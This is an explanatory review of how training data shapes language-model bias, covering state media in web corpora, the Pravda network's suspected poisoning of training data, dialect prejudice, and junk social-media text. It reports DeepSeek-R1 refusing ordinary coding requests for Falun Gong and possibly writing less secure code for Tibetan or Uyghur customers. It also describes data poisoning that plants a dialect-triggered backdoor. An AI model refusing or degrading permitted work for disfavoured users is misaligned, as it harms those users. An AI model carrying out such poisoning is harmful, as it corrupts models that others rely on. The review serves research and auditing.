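Chinese has so much web text that state media makes up only a small share of it, but the share can be much higher in languages with less text online. In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues published *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, along with WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages. They collected the articles from two public training corpora, FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2. Without duplicates, the total is about 58 million.

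"State media" here means any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. Li and colleagues separate the outlets that governments control editorially from the independent ones. The last column below is the product of their two figures, which gives controlled outlets' share of all pages in each language.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
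|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The 17.8% figure for Uyghur therefore overstates the amount of controlled text. A controlled outlet in Uyghur may also not be Chinese, since the database that Li and colleagues used has classed the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled since 2025. Even so, about one Uyghur page in ten comes from an outlet under some government's editorial control. Based on the earlier tally, a few outlets should have much more influence on a model's answers in a language with so little other text, but Li and colleagues did not test this by training models on the articles.

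Li and colleagues put state media's share at only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese, counting pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues found a higher Chinese share, 1.64%, counting copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of their matched documents came from a known government or news site. Although the corpora differ, this suggests that counting websites misses most of the text that has spread from them.

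In English, controlled outlets grew from 39% of state-media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but only from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, because state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Most of the recent jump in their share of state-media pages occurred because independent broadcasters began blocking web crawlers. When outlets keep their articles out of training data to protect their work, they may leave state-controlled outlets with a larger share of the news that remains.

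### The Pravda network

The Chinese state probably wrote its news for Chinese readers, but some researchers think that a Russian operation publishes text mainly for language models. This operation, the Pravda network, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in a year.

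Few people seem to read these sites. One has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in February 2025 that the sites were therefore probably meant for AI systems. Its researchers called the practice "LLM grooming", although they wrote only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The practice counts as data poisoning if the sites are in fact intended to influence AI systems.

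The evidence of intent is mostly indirect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not why the Pravda network exists. The operators of a site with few readers could also be trying to rank well in search engines or to impress whoever pays for it.

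In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that it had tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and that they repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test a month later in which four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts, repeated from two countries. Only 5% of these answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

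The two audits used different questions and scoring methods. The second team criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure claims, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The second audit's sample was small, and about two-thirds of its 21 false answers came from one chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ordinary users see false claims, because both teams based their prompts on known disinformation.

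The second team attributes its results to "data voids", subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow prompts, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad, widely debunked claims. The team argues that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts.

Planted text should also work best on obscure subjects, which weakens this argument. A network that publishes millions of articles could be deliberately filling the voids. Lawfare attributes some failures to false stories that happen to fill a gap and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the models.

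### Training or live search

Neither audit can show that the models learned the claims in pretraining, because both tested finished chatbots, many of which can search the web while they answer. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page most likely found it through search. In the second audit, Copilot produced almost all of the citations, while Gemini gave most of the false answers. Those answers may have come from training, from other web pages, or from a tendency to accept the question's premise.

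The timing also makes pretraining less likely to be the main cause. The audited chatbots were already in use by spring 2025, but nearly all of the English-language items that DFRLab counted in Common Crawl arrived after late 2024. The few earlier items would be unlikely to cause widespread errors, although developers may have collected the pages in other ways. The early audits are therefore weak evidence for or against pretraining as a cause of errors in models trained since then.

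Search can introduce a slant even if the training data is clean. Li and colleagues tested four models on 251 territorial disputes, adding retrieved state-media articles to each prompt. In 8 of the 16 setups, the models' English answers about who controls a territory matched Wikipedia less often than they did without retrieved text. They matched it more often in only two setups.

The team first gave the models articles only from the country associated with the language of the question. The answers differed most between languages when the models received the English versions, which governments write for foreign readers. Articles from all the rival claimants made the answers more consistent across languages, but no more accurate.

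An auditor could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the false answers disappear, search was responsible. Otherwise, the auditor could compare two models from the same developer, one whose training data ended before the network's pages became common on the web and one whose data ended after. A rise in false answers on subjects the network covered heavily, but not on similar subjects it ignored, would be fairly good evidence that training had an effect.

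### Filtering Russian propaganda from a new model

Some developers are already trying to keep this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, built by the Latvian company Tilde. The developers first removed pages from websites on lists of known propaganda sources, including sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text.

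They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The second step can catch propaganda copied to sites that aren't on any list, which is important if Russian propaganda spreads to other sites as Chinese state text does.

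But sorting by subject doesn't distinguish propaganda from criticism of it, so the filter would also delete a Russian historian's account of Stalin's purges or an exiled newspaper's report on the war in Ukraine. Propaganda that the program places in another group would remain, and it may become more influential because fewer documents in Russian would compete with it. The model can still learn about these subjects from other languages, but the language gaps in the Chinese studies suggest that it may not fully use that knowledge when someone asks in Russian.

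Bergmanis and colleagues tested the base model on grammar, reading comprehension and general knowledge. These benchmarks can't show whether the filter reduced political slant. A direct test would be to train two smaller models, one with the deleted documents and one without, then ask both about Ukraine in Russian and in Latvian.

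## When an irrelevant detail changes the answer: dialect and political terms

A model can describe China differently in Chinese and in English. Smaller changes to a prompt can also alter an answer, even when they are irrelevant to the question. Researchers have found that the dialect of a quoted speaker can have this effect, and there is weaker evidence that the location of a customer who wants computer code can too.

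Both findings come from paired tests. Several later studies support the dialect result. The code result comes from one security company, and an independent attempt to reproduce it failed.

### The same sentence in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same content in two dialects and judge the speakers.

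The team used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standardised American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation changed "be" to "am". The team put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next.

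For each adjective they averaged a log ratio over all the pairs:

score = average of log [ p(adjective | African American English) / p(adjective | standardised English) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after the original tweet and 0.01 after the translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means dialect made no difference on average.

The adjectives came from a series of surveys, starting in 1933, that asked Americans which traits they associated with different ethnic groups. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Human answers became more favourable in later surveys, but the models' associations with the dialect were less favourable than the human answers in any of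 the surveys.

Hofmann and colleagues found that a single dialect feature, such as "finna" for something about to happen, was enough to strengthen the stereotypes, and tweets with more of these features strengthened them further. They also tested Appalachian English and text containing random noise, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

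### Jobs and verdicts

The team then ran two kinds of mock trial in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They reused the earlier tweets, which didn't come from court cases. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standardised English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of the African American English writers and 22.8% of the standardised English writers.

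These percentages reveal little about how an AI system would decide a real case, because "insufficient evidence" was not an available answer. They are still useful for comparing the dialects, since a tweet about a bad dream is equally irrelevant to guilt in both. However, the published figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in content as well as dialect. The second set is more realistic, but it isn't a strict paired test. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results overall.

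The models also linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations most strongly linked to it, and psychologist, professor and economist were among the least. This association is less clearly faulty, because unequal access to education and work can create a real correlation between dialect and occupation, which a model may be reproducing when it predicts a speaker's job. Using that correlation to screen job applicants would still be unfair. The adjectives and verdicts are more clearly faulty, because nothing in the tweets supports "lazy" or a conviction.

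### What human feedback changed

To see whether post-training removes the prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. They measured the stereotypes separately with prompts that named a race and with dialect alone. In the table below, strength is how much more a model favoured the stereotypes from the 1933 survey than other adjectives. Favourability runs from −2 to 2.

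| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength when the prompt names a race | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability when the prompt names a race | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Strength when only the dialect differs | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability when only the dialect differs | −1.146 | −1.029 |

The open stereotypes became weaker and much more favourable, while the changes in the dialect rows are small enough to be chance. According to the paper's abstract, such training widens the gap between open and hidden stereotypes. The gap widened because the open ones improved, and the hidden ones did not clearly get worse. Post-training seems to have changed the model's explicit statements about African Americans but not its association with their dialect.

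This comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI did not build them as an experiment, so other differences in their training may have contributed to the result. But there was a similar pattern across model sizes. Larger models showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice, even though they processed the dialect better.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives when the prompt named African Americans and only unfavourable ones when the prompt used their dialect. A rule against racial stereotypes seems to apply selectively, when the prompt names the race but not when the grammar implies it. A developer who tests only prompts that name a race would conclude that the problem is solved.

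### Tests on newer models

The newest model in that study dates from 2023, but later models have shown the prejudice too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

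When the models rated the tweets one at a time, they gave the standardised versions higher scores on good traits and lower scores on bad ones. The gaps were mostly small to moderate. The average gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations of the within-pair differences for how articulate a tweet was, and below 0.2, which is negligible, for determination.

The gaps mostly grew when the models were given both versions of a tweet together. In DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about 52% on average and became large for every trait except determination, though some other Llama models showed no consistent growth. The increase is a little surprising, because putting the two versions together should make it more obvious that they mean the same thing. It also matters for hiring, where an employer may ask a model to rank candidates against each other.

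The models in this study rated the tweet, not the person who wrote it. A narrow idea of good writing may partly explain a low score for articulateness, but it doesn't explain a higher score for laziness as easily.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models are less prejudiced when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and named its dialect. Post-training may teach a model to be careful with the word "Black" but not with the phrase "African-American Vernacular English". When the models rated tweets one at a time, the labels had less effect, and slightly reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

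*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, September 2026) extends the result to housing and to other dialects. Abdullah and Orji tested ten models with four varieties of English. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than they did standardised American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. The models associated each dialect with a different set of stereotypes, which is further evidence against a single, general bias towards non-standard English.

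### Where the dialect association comes from

Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice comes from pretraining text. The web contains parodies of African American English, for example, and a model trained to predict them will learn what tends to accompany the dialect. Developers, they suggest, filter out much of the open racism and then train against the rest, but have no comparable step for hidden racism. This explanation is reasonable and would make the prejudice a case of skew, but the team did not change any training text to test it.

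Later stages of training could also contribute. Reward models score a model's answers during preference training. Earlier work summarised in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that they were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English and often scored it lower. The summary also reports that data filters disproportionately remove text in the dialect from pretraining corpora. If the filters remove ordinary conversation but leave parodies on respectable-looking pages, the remaining examples of the dialect would be more hostile than those on the original web. None of these studies measured whether that happens.

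A direct test would be to train two small models, one with the parodies and one without, and give both the same pairs of tweets before and after post-training.

### Adding poison to an existing bias

An existing bias could reduce the number of documents an attacker needs to plant. By the earlier tally, if an insult follows a phrase 100 times in 1,000 and the neutral alternative follows it the other 900 times, an attacker needs 800 planted documents to make the two equally common. If the insult already follows the phrase 400 times, the attacker needs only 200. This is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a false claim was easier to plant when the original model already gave it some probability.

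A dialect would also make an unusual backdoor trigger. Its speakers would set off the planted behaviour without knowing, and a tester who writes only in standardised English would miss it.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tried to create such a backdoor. They worked with finished assistants, so their study concerns instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, rather than pretraining. They added 4 to 200 planted examples to a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Each planted example paired a prompt in African American English with a toxic answer that matched one of ten racial stereotypes. They then gave the models prompts in both dialects and used a program called Detoxify to score how toxic the answers were.

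The table shows the scores for two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. "AAE" stands for African American English and "SE" for standardised English.

| Planted examples | Approximate clean examples | 1B, AAE | 1B, SE | 3B, AAE | 3B, SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
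| 200 | 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.6 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The table only weakly supports the abstract's claims that even minimal exposure to poisoned data significantly increases toxicity for African American English and that larger models are more susceptible. In four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model, toxicity for the dialect was lower than in the clean version. The larger model's toxicity was higher than the smaller model's in only three of the six.

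Neither the number of planted examples nor their share of the data explains the results. When 200 examples made up a smaller share, the 1B model's score rose from 23.8 to 66.1, but the 3B model's score fell from 35.1 to 2.4. The paper gives one score per condition and reports no repeated training runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

The poison sometimes also affected the other dialect. In the 1B model, 200 planted examples among 4,000 raised the scores for both dialects about fortyfold. The gap between the dialects grew in points, but this does not show that standardised English was unaffected.

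Results for two more models are also mixed. The effect was clearest in Mistral 7B, whose toxicity score for African American English rose from about 1 to 5.5 with only four planted examples, and to between 10 and 20 with larger doses. Qwen2.5 1.5B's score hardly changed until the last condition, when it jumped to 24.1. Qwen sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its measured toxicity.

Toxicity scores can miss a polite answer that relies on a stereotype, so Abbas and colleagues used GPT-4o to check answers for the ten stereotypes. It found them in 72% of the 3B model's answers at the highest poison rate. For Mistral and Qwen, it found them in roughly a third to a half of answers, and the share didn't rise steadily with the poison rate. The published tables don't give a figure for the clean versions of those two models, so it isn't clear how much of their stereotyping came from the poison.

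The poisoned models also produced racial slurs that were not in the planted text, in response to prompts that the clean models had refused. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the poison had weakened the models' safeguards and exposed biases from pretraining. They could well be right, but as they note, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

The study doesn't show that existing prejudice made the attack easier, because it used only one dialect. Testing that would require pairing the same number of toxic answers with a style of English that carries no comparable stereotype. If the attack needed fewer examples with African American English, the existing association would be a likely reason. Repeating the experiment in pretraining would probably be more expensive, since the dialect appears in far more places than a made-up trigger string.

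### Code for a customer in Tibet

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a test of the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the model that January and made its parameters public. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

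The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. A version might state that the code was for a financial institution, that the customer was in Taiwan, both, or neither. Each model attempted every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then graded the code's security from 1 to 5.

Without any added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure and a generous one:

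(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 0.43

The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline. Nearly three-quarters of the answers for the Tibetan system still passed.

Part of this rise may be unrelated to Tibet. CrowdStrike had given some of its results to the Washington Post two months earlier. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, from Tom's Hardware, repeats the Post's figure of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no political term. CrowdStrike reported the same 45% refusal rate for Falun Gong both times, so the two accounts probably use the same data. If they do, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 percentage points.

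Each combination had 250 answers, so these percentages would be 57 and 68 flawed answers. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. Pooling many combinations could give much firmer evidence than this one, but the report doesn't include the pooled rates or the tests behind them.

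Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results. He notes that the report gives no separate rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet, and assumes that those rates were less striking. With 121 combinations to choose from, selection could matter a good deal. Even if the true rate were 19% for every combination, the highest measured rate would be around 25% by chance.

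The largest reported increase was for an industrial control system run by the Islamic State, at 42.1%. But this isn't a clean paired test, because a violent group's identity is relevant to whether a model should help. This example also isn't specific to Chinese politics.

CrowdStrike gives two examples of flawed code. For a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote PayPal code that stored secret values in the program itself and wasn't valid PHP, yet it described the code as following PayPal's best practices. For a Uyghur community website, it built an app with password storage and an administrators' page but no working login check, so anyone could open that page. A football fan club's site had less severe flaws, but CrowdStrike doesn't give rates for that comparison, and the Uyghur prompt included several political terms.

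The automated grader is another source of doubt. It agreed with a human on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 checked answers. Random grading mistakes would tend to hide a difference rather than create one, but the word "Tibet" might bias the grader if it appeared in the grader's input, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the grader was given the prompts.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security products and its report ends by inviting readers to start a free trial. A congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices soon cited the finding. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason to want the full data and an independent check.

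### Refusals after a finished plan

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. This gap is far too large to be chance, and it does not depend on a grader's view of what makes code secure.

DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning before its answer, and CrowdStrike examined that reasoning for the refused requests. It typically contained a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. Sometimes it described Falun Gong as sensitive and then returned to the technical task. The final answer was still a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike had added no outside filter, so it calls this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch".

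The refusals are a fairly clear example of selective logic. The same request from a different customer would usually get the code, and the plan shows that the model could write it. The stock apology looks like it was learned in post-training, where assistants are taught to refuse, though its wording alone doesn't prove that.

### An unsuccessful repeat

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes four attempts to reproduce the effect on code, made with a colleague in a research training programme:

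- They gave the model 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's trigger terms and a control, and had a language model grade the answers from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the grades with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to a particular attack.
- They tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 tasks from an existing security benchmark, which checks code with a fixed program instead of a language model.

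None showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. In the general programming test, the model began to refuse only when the prompt described the customer as part of a "Falun Gong terrorist group", a detail that is relevant to the request.

This is useful evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With 100 answers per condition, the initial test would miss a rise from 19% to 27% more often than not. Its baseline was already 85%, which left little room for the code to get worse. The gap between 19% and 85% suggests the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks and grading instructions. According to the post, CrowdStrike left out many details of its method. The post's writers also say they lack a background in security.

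### What could cause the difference

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but its preferred explanation is an unintended side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training to make its models comply. That training could have taught the model to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with negative things in general, and the association could have affected its code. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

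The Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* mentions deliberate sabotage as a possible explanation. It also suggests that the training data may include poorer code from regions such as Tibet. The model could also have learned to link these groups with hostile language from Chinese state media, which Waight and colleagues found in a public corpus. Either kind of training data would count as skew, but CrowdStrike has not shown that pretraining text is responsible.

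CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike gives no figures for this model but reports that it often showed even more extreme biases, although Meta had done its pretraining. This complicates the pretraining explanations, because the smaller model may have picked up the bias from R1's answers. That still wouldn't explain how R1 acquired it.

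Other research helps explain some of DeepSeek's political behaviour, but not the flaws in its code. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) attributes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to post-training combined with filters in the deployed service. Independent groups have reduced the model's political refusals by fine-tuning it on uncensored answers. Their results don't show when it learned to refuse, because fine-tuning can also alter behaviour learned in pretraining.

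Where the model is hosted also seems to matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 sensitive questions about China differed from those of a comparison group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not. On American politics, both versions answered much like the comparison group. Anyone who repeats the code test should therefore state which version they used.

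*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of activations in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponds to alignment with the Chinese government. If suppressing that pattern made the code for Tibetan customers as secure as the rest, the political explanation would look much stronger, but it would still be unclear whether the pattern came from pretraining or post-training.

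DeepSeek's newer models still treat these subjects differently. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests based on harmless claims but 18% of those based on factually grounded criticism of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the requests based on criticism (83%) than of those based on harmless claims (70%). The benchmark didn't include programming, so whether political terms affect the newer models' code remains untested.

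An experimenter could separate the causes by first testing the public base model from which DeepSeek made R1. A base model can complete a program whose opening comment names the customer, so the same comparison is possible before any post-training. The test should include places such as Bhutan, which probably have little code online but are less politically sensitive in China. If the base model's code were worse for both Tibet and Bhutan, uneven training data would be the likely cause. If only the finished assistant wrote worse code, and only for Tibet, the evidence would favour CrowdStrike's explanation.

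## Junk and machine-written text, and its effect on reasoning

Training text can also damage a model's reasoning on subjects the text never mentions. Social media posts are a likely cause, because most are short and few show how the writer reached a conclusion. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four small models on posts from Twitter/X. Short, popular posts made the models worse at answering science questions step by step. Language models also write a growing share of the web, and their text can carry biases into the training data of later models.

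### Two definitions of junk

The team started from a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first counted a post as junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. This definition ignores what a post says, so a short, accurate post can count as junk if enough people liked it.

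The second definition was based on content. GPT-4o-mini labelled a post as junk if it contained, for example, clickbait, conspiracy theories or boasts about a glamorous life. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

Each training set held about 1.22 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. The team then instruction-tuned every model, including the originals, on 5,000 examples so that the comparison was fair.

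The table shows how Llama 3 8B then scored on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, when prompted to think step by step. The original model scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk in the training set | Accuracy, junk defined by popularity and length | Accuracy, junk defined by content |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
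| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

Under the first definition of junk, based on popularity and length, accuracy fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Under the second, accuracy fell only when the training set was entirely junk, and replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts prevented the damage. The evidence for a gradual effect therefore comes mostly from the first definition.

Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower after all-junk training than after all-control training, while the other three, all from the Qwen family, scored 3.9 to 6.7 points lower. Larger size may give little protection. Without step-by-step prompting, junk training lowered the score of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters by about 5 points relative to the original, and that of the 8B model by 5.9.

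Safety also got worse, but how much the junk posts contributed depended on how junk was defined. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the original Llama had a risk score of 61.4 out of 100. Under the first definition, training on the control posts raised the score to 68.0, while training on the junk posts raised it to 88.8, a clear difference. Under the second definition, the high-quality control posts raised it to 83.8 and the junk posts to 84.4, so nearly all of the increase occurred even without junk.

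The paper also reports an increase in "dark traits" on a personality questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular posts and to 75.7 after the short, popular ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored below 3 whatever it trained on, so Llama's large increases don't generalise even to a model of similar size.

### Answers without the reasoning

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort Llama's wrong answers by type. They call three types of failure "thought-skipping": answering without reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and making a plan but leaving out some of its steps. In the model trained on short, popular posts, 84% of the failures had no reasoning.

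That share was above 70% for every model in the comparison, so it is weaker evidence of the junk's effect than it appears. Llama already failed mostly by answering without reasoning, and the junk made it fail more often.

A second count in the paper's appendix separates the effect of popularity from that of length. In this count, only 74.8% of the junk-trained model's failures had no reasoning, and the three types of thought-skipping together made up 86.6%. A failure could have several labels in the main count, while the percentages in the appendix add up to 100, which may explain some of the difference. The junk-trained model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, so about 375 of its errors had no reasoning. A model trained on short posts regardless of popularity got 402 wrong, and only about 120 of those had no reasoning.

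When the team selected posts by popularity alone, accuracy was 54.1% after training on popular posts and 70.7% after training on unpopular ones. This gap was wider than the one produced by selecting for length alone, so shortness alone doesn't explain the result. Nobody knows why popularity matters so much. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the controls, but they had an equally varied vocabulary and fewer duplicates. Xing and colleagues treat the differences in tone as possible contributors but haven't tested them separately.

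Both counts cover only wrong answers, so they don't include cases where the model skipped its reasoning and was right anyway. Without knowing how often that happened, we can't judge how much of the lost accuracy the skipping caused.

In thought-skipping, the model seems to reason less on science questions in general. Nobody has shown that it drops its reasoning for some subjects and keeps it for comparable ones, so on this evidence thought-skipping is not selective logic. It is not a faulty association either.

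### Junk compared with ordinary web text

The control posts in the first definition were unusual, since few real posts are that long and have no engagement. In a later version of the paper, the team added two comparison sets of the same size that were more natural: a random sample of posts and C4, a public corpus of ordinary web pages.

| Extra training text for Llama 3 8B | Step-by-step accuracy | Score on long documents | Risk on harmful requests |
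|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages lowered step-by-step accuracy by 10.6 points, compared with 20 points for junk. The 9.4-point difference is much smaller than the 14.9 points given in the paper's abstract. Random posts harmed reasoning no more than ordinary web pages did.

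The results were different for long documents, where the model has to find and combine details in about 4,000 tokens of text. Training on ordinary web pages hardly affected the score, while training on even random social media posts lowered it by 17.5 points. Training on very short texts probably weakens the model's use of distant context, which would make this the most convincing evidence of damage specific to social media.

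The size of all these effects depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, so no single number describes how harmful the junk is. At a tenth of the usual rate, the junk-trained model scored 87.6 on long documents and the control model 91.9. At ten times the usual rate, the scores were 11.6 and 40.3, so even the control posts severely damaged the model. The junk did more harm than the control posts at every rate.

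### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama with up to 50,000 instruction-tuning examples, which held 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Separately, they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, followed by instruction tuning. Instruction tuning alone helped more, but neither method restored the original scores. The middle column below is based on the assumption that the team measured the remaining gaps against the same original model as before.

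| Measure | Points worse than the original after junk | Points worse after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step accuracy | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Score on long documents | 22.9 | 9 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

The paper concludes that the model has deeply internalised the damage. That conclusion is too strong, because the data used for the repair may have been poor. Training on C4 lowered the step-by-step accuracy of an undamaged Llama to 66.6%, so more C4 was unlikely to bring a damaged one back to 77.2%. The instruction-tuning examples could have a similar limit. A fairer test would train an undamaged model on the same 50,000 examples and compare the two.

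The team also tried to fix the answers without training, by giving the damaged model a list of the faults in its reasoning and asking it to try again. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism, thought-skipping fell to about its original level within six attempts. When the damaged model criticised itself, it wrote out more reasoning but made more errors than before. So the missing steps are more than a formatting problem. However, GPT-4o-mini also supplied facts and logic, which would help almost any weaker model.

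### What this implies for full pretraining

The experiment is good evidence that a developer shouldn't update a finished assistant on a narrow stream of popular posts. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of such posts in an ordinary pretraining corpus. The junk set made up all the added text, but its 1.22 million tokens would be about one part in 12 million of the text that the largest K2-Horizon model trained on. Xing and colleagues say they didn't set out to simulate full pretraining, and they acknowledge that other text may dilute low-quality posts there.

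The share of junk in a corpus should matter more than the total amount, because every document, clean or not, affects how long and how carefully a model writes. The finding that a small, fixed number of documents can plant a backdoor therefore doesn't apply to junk.

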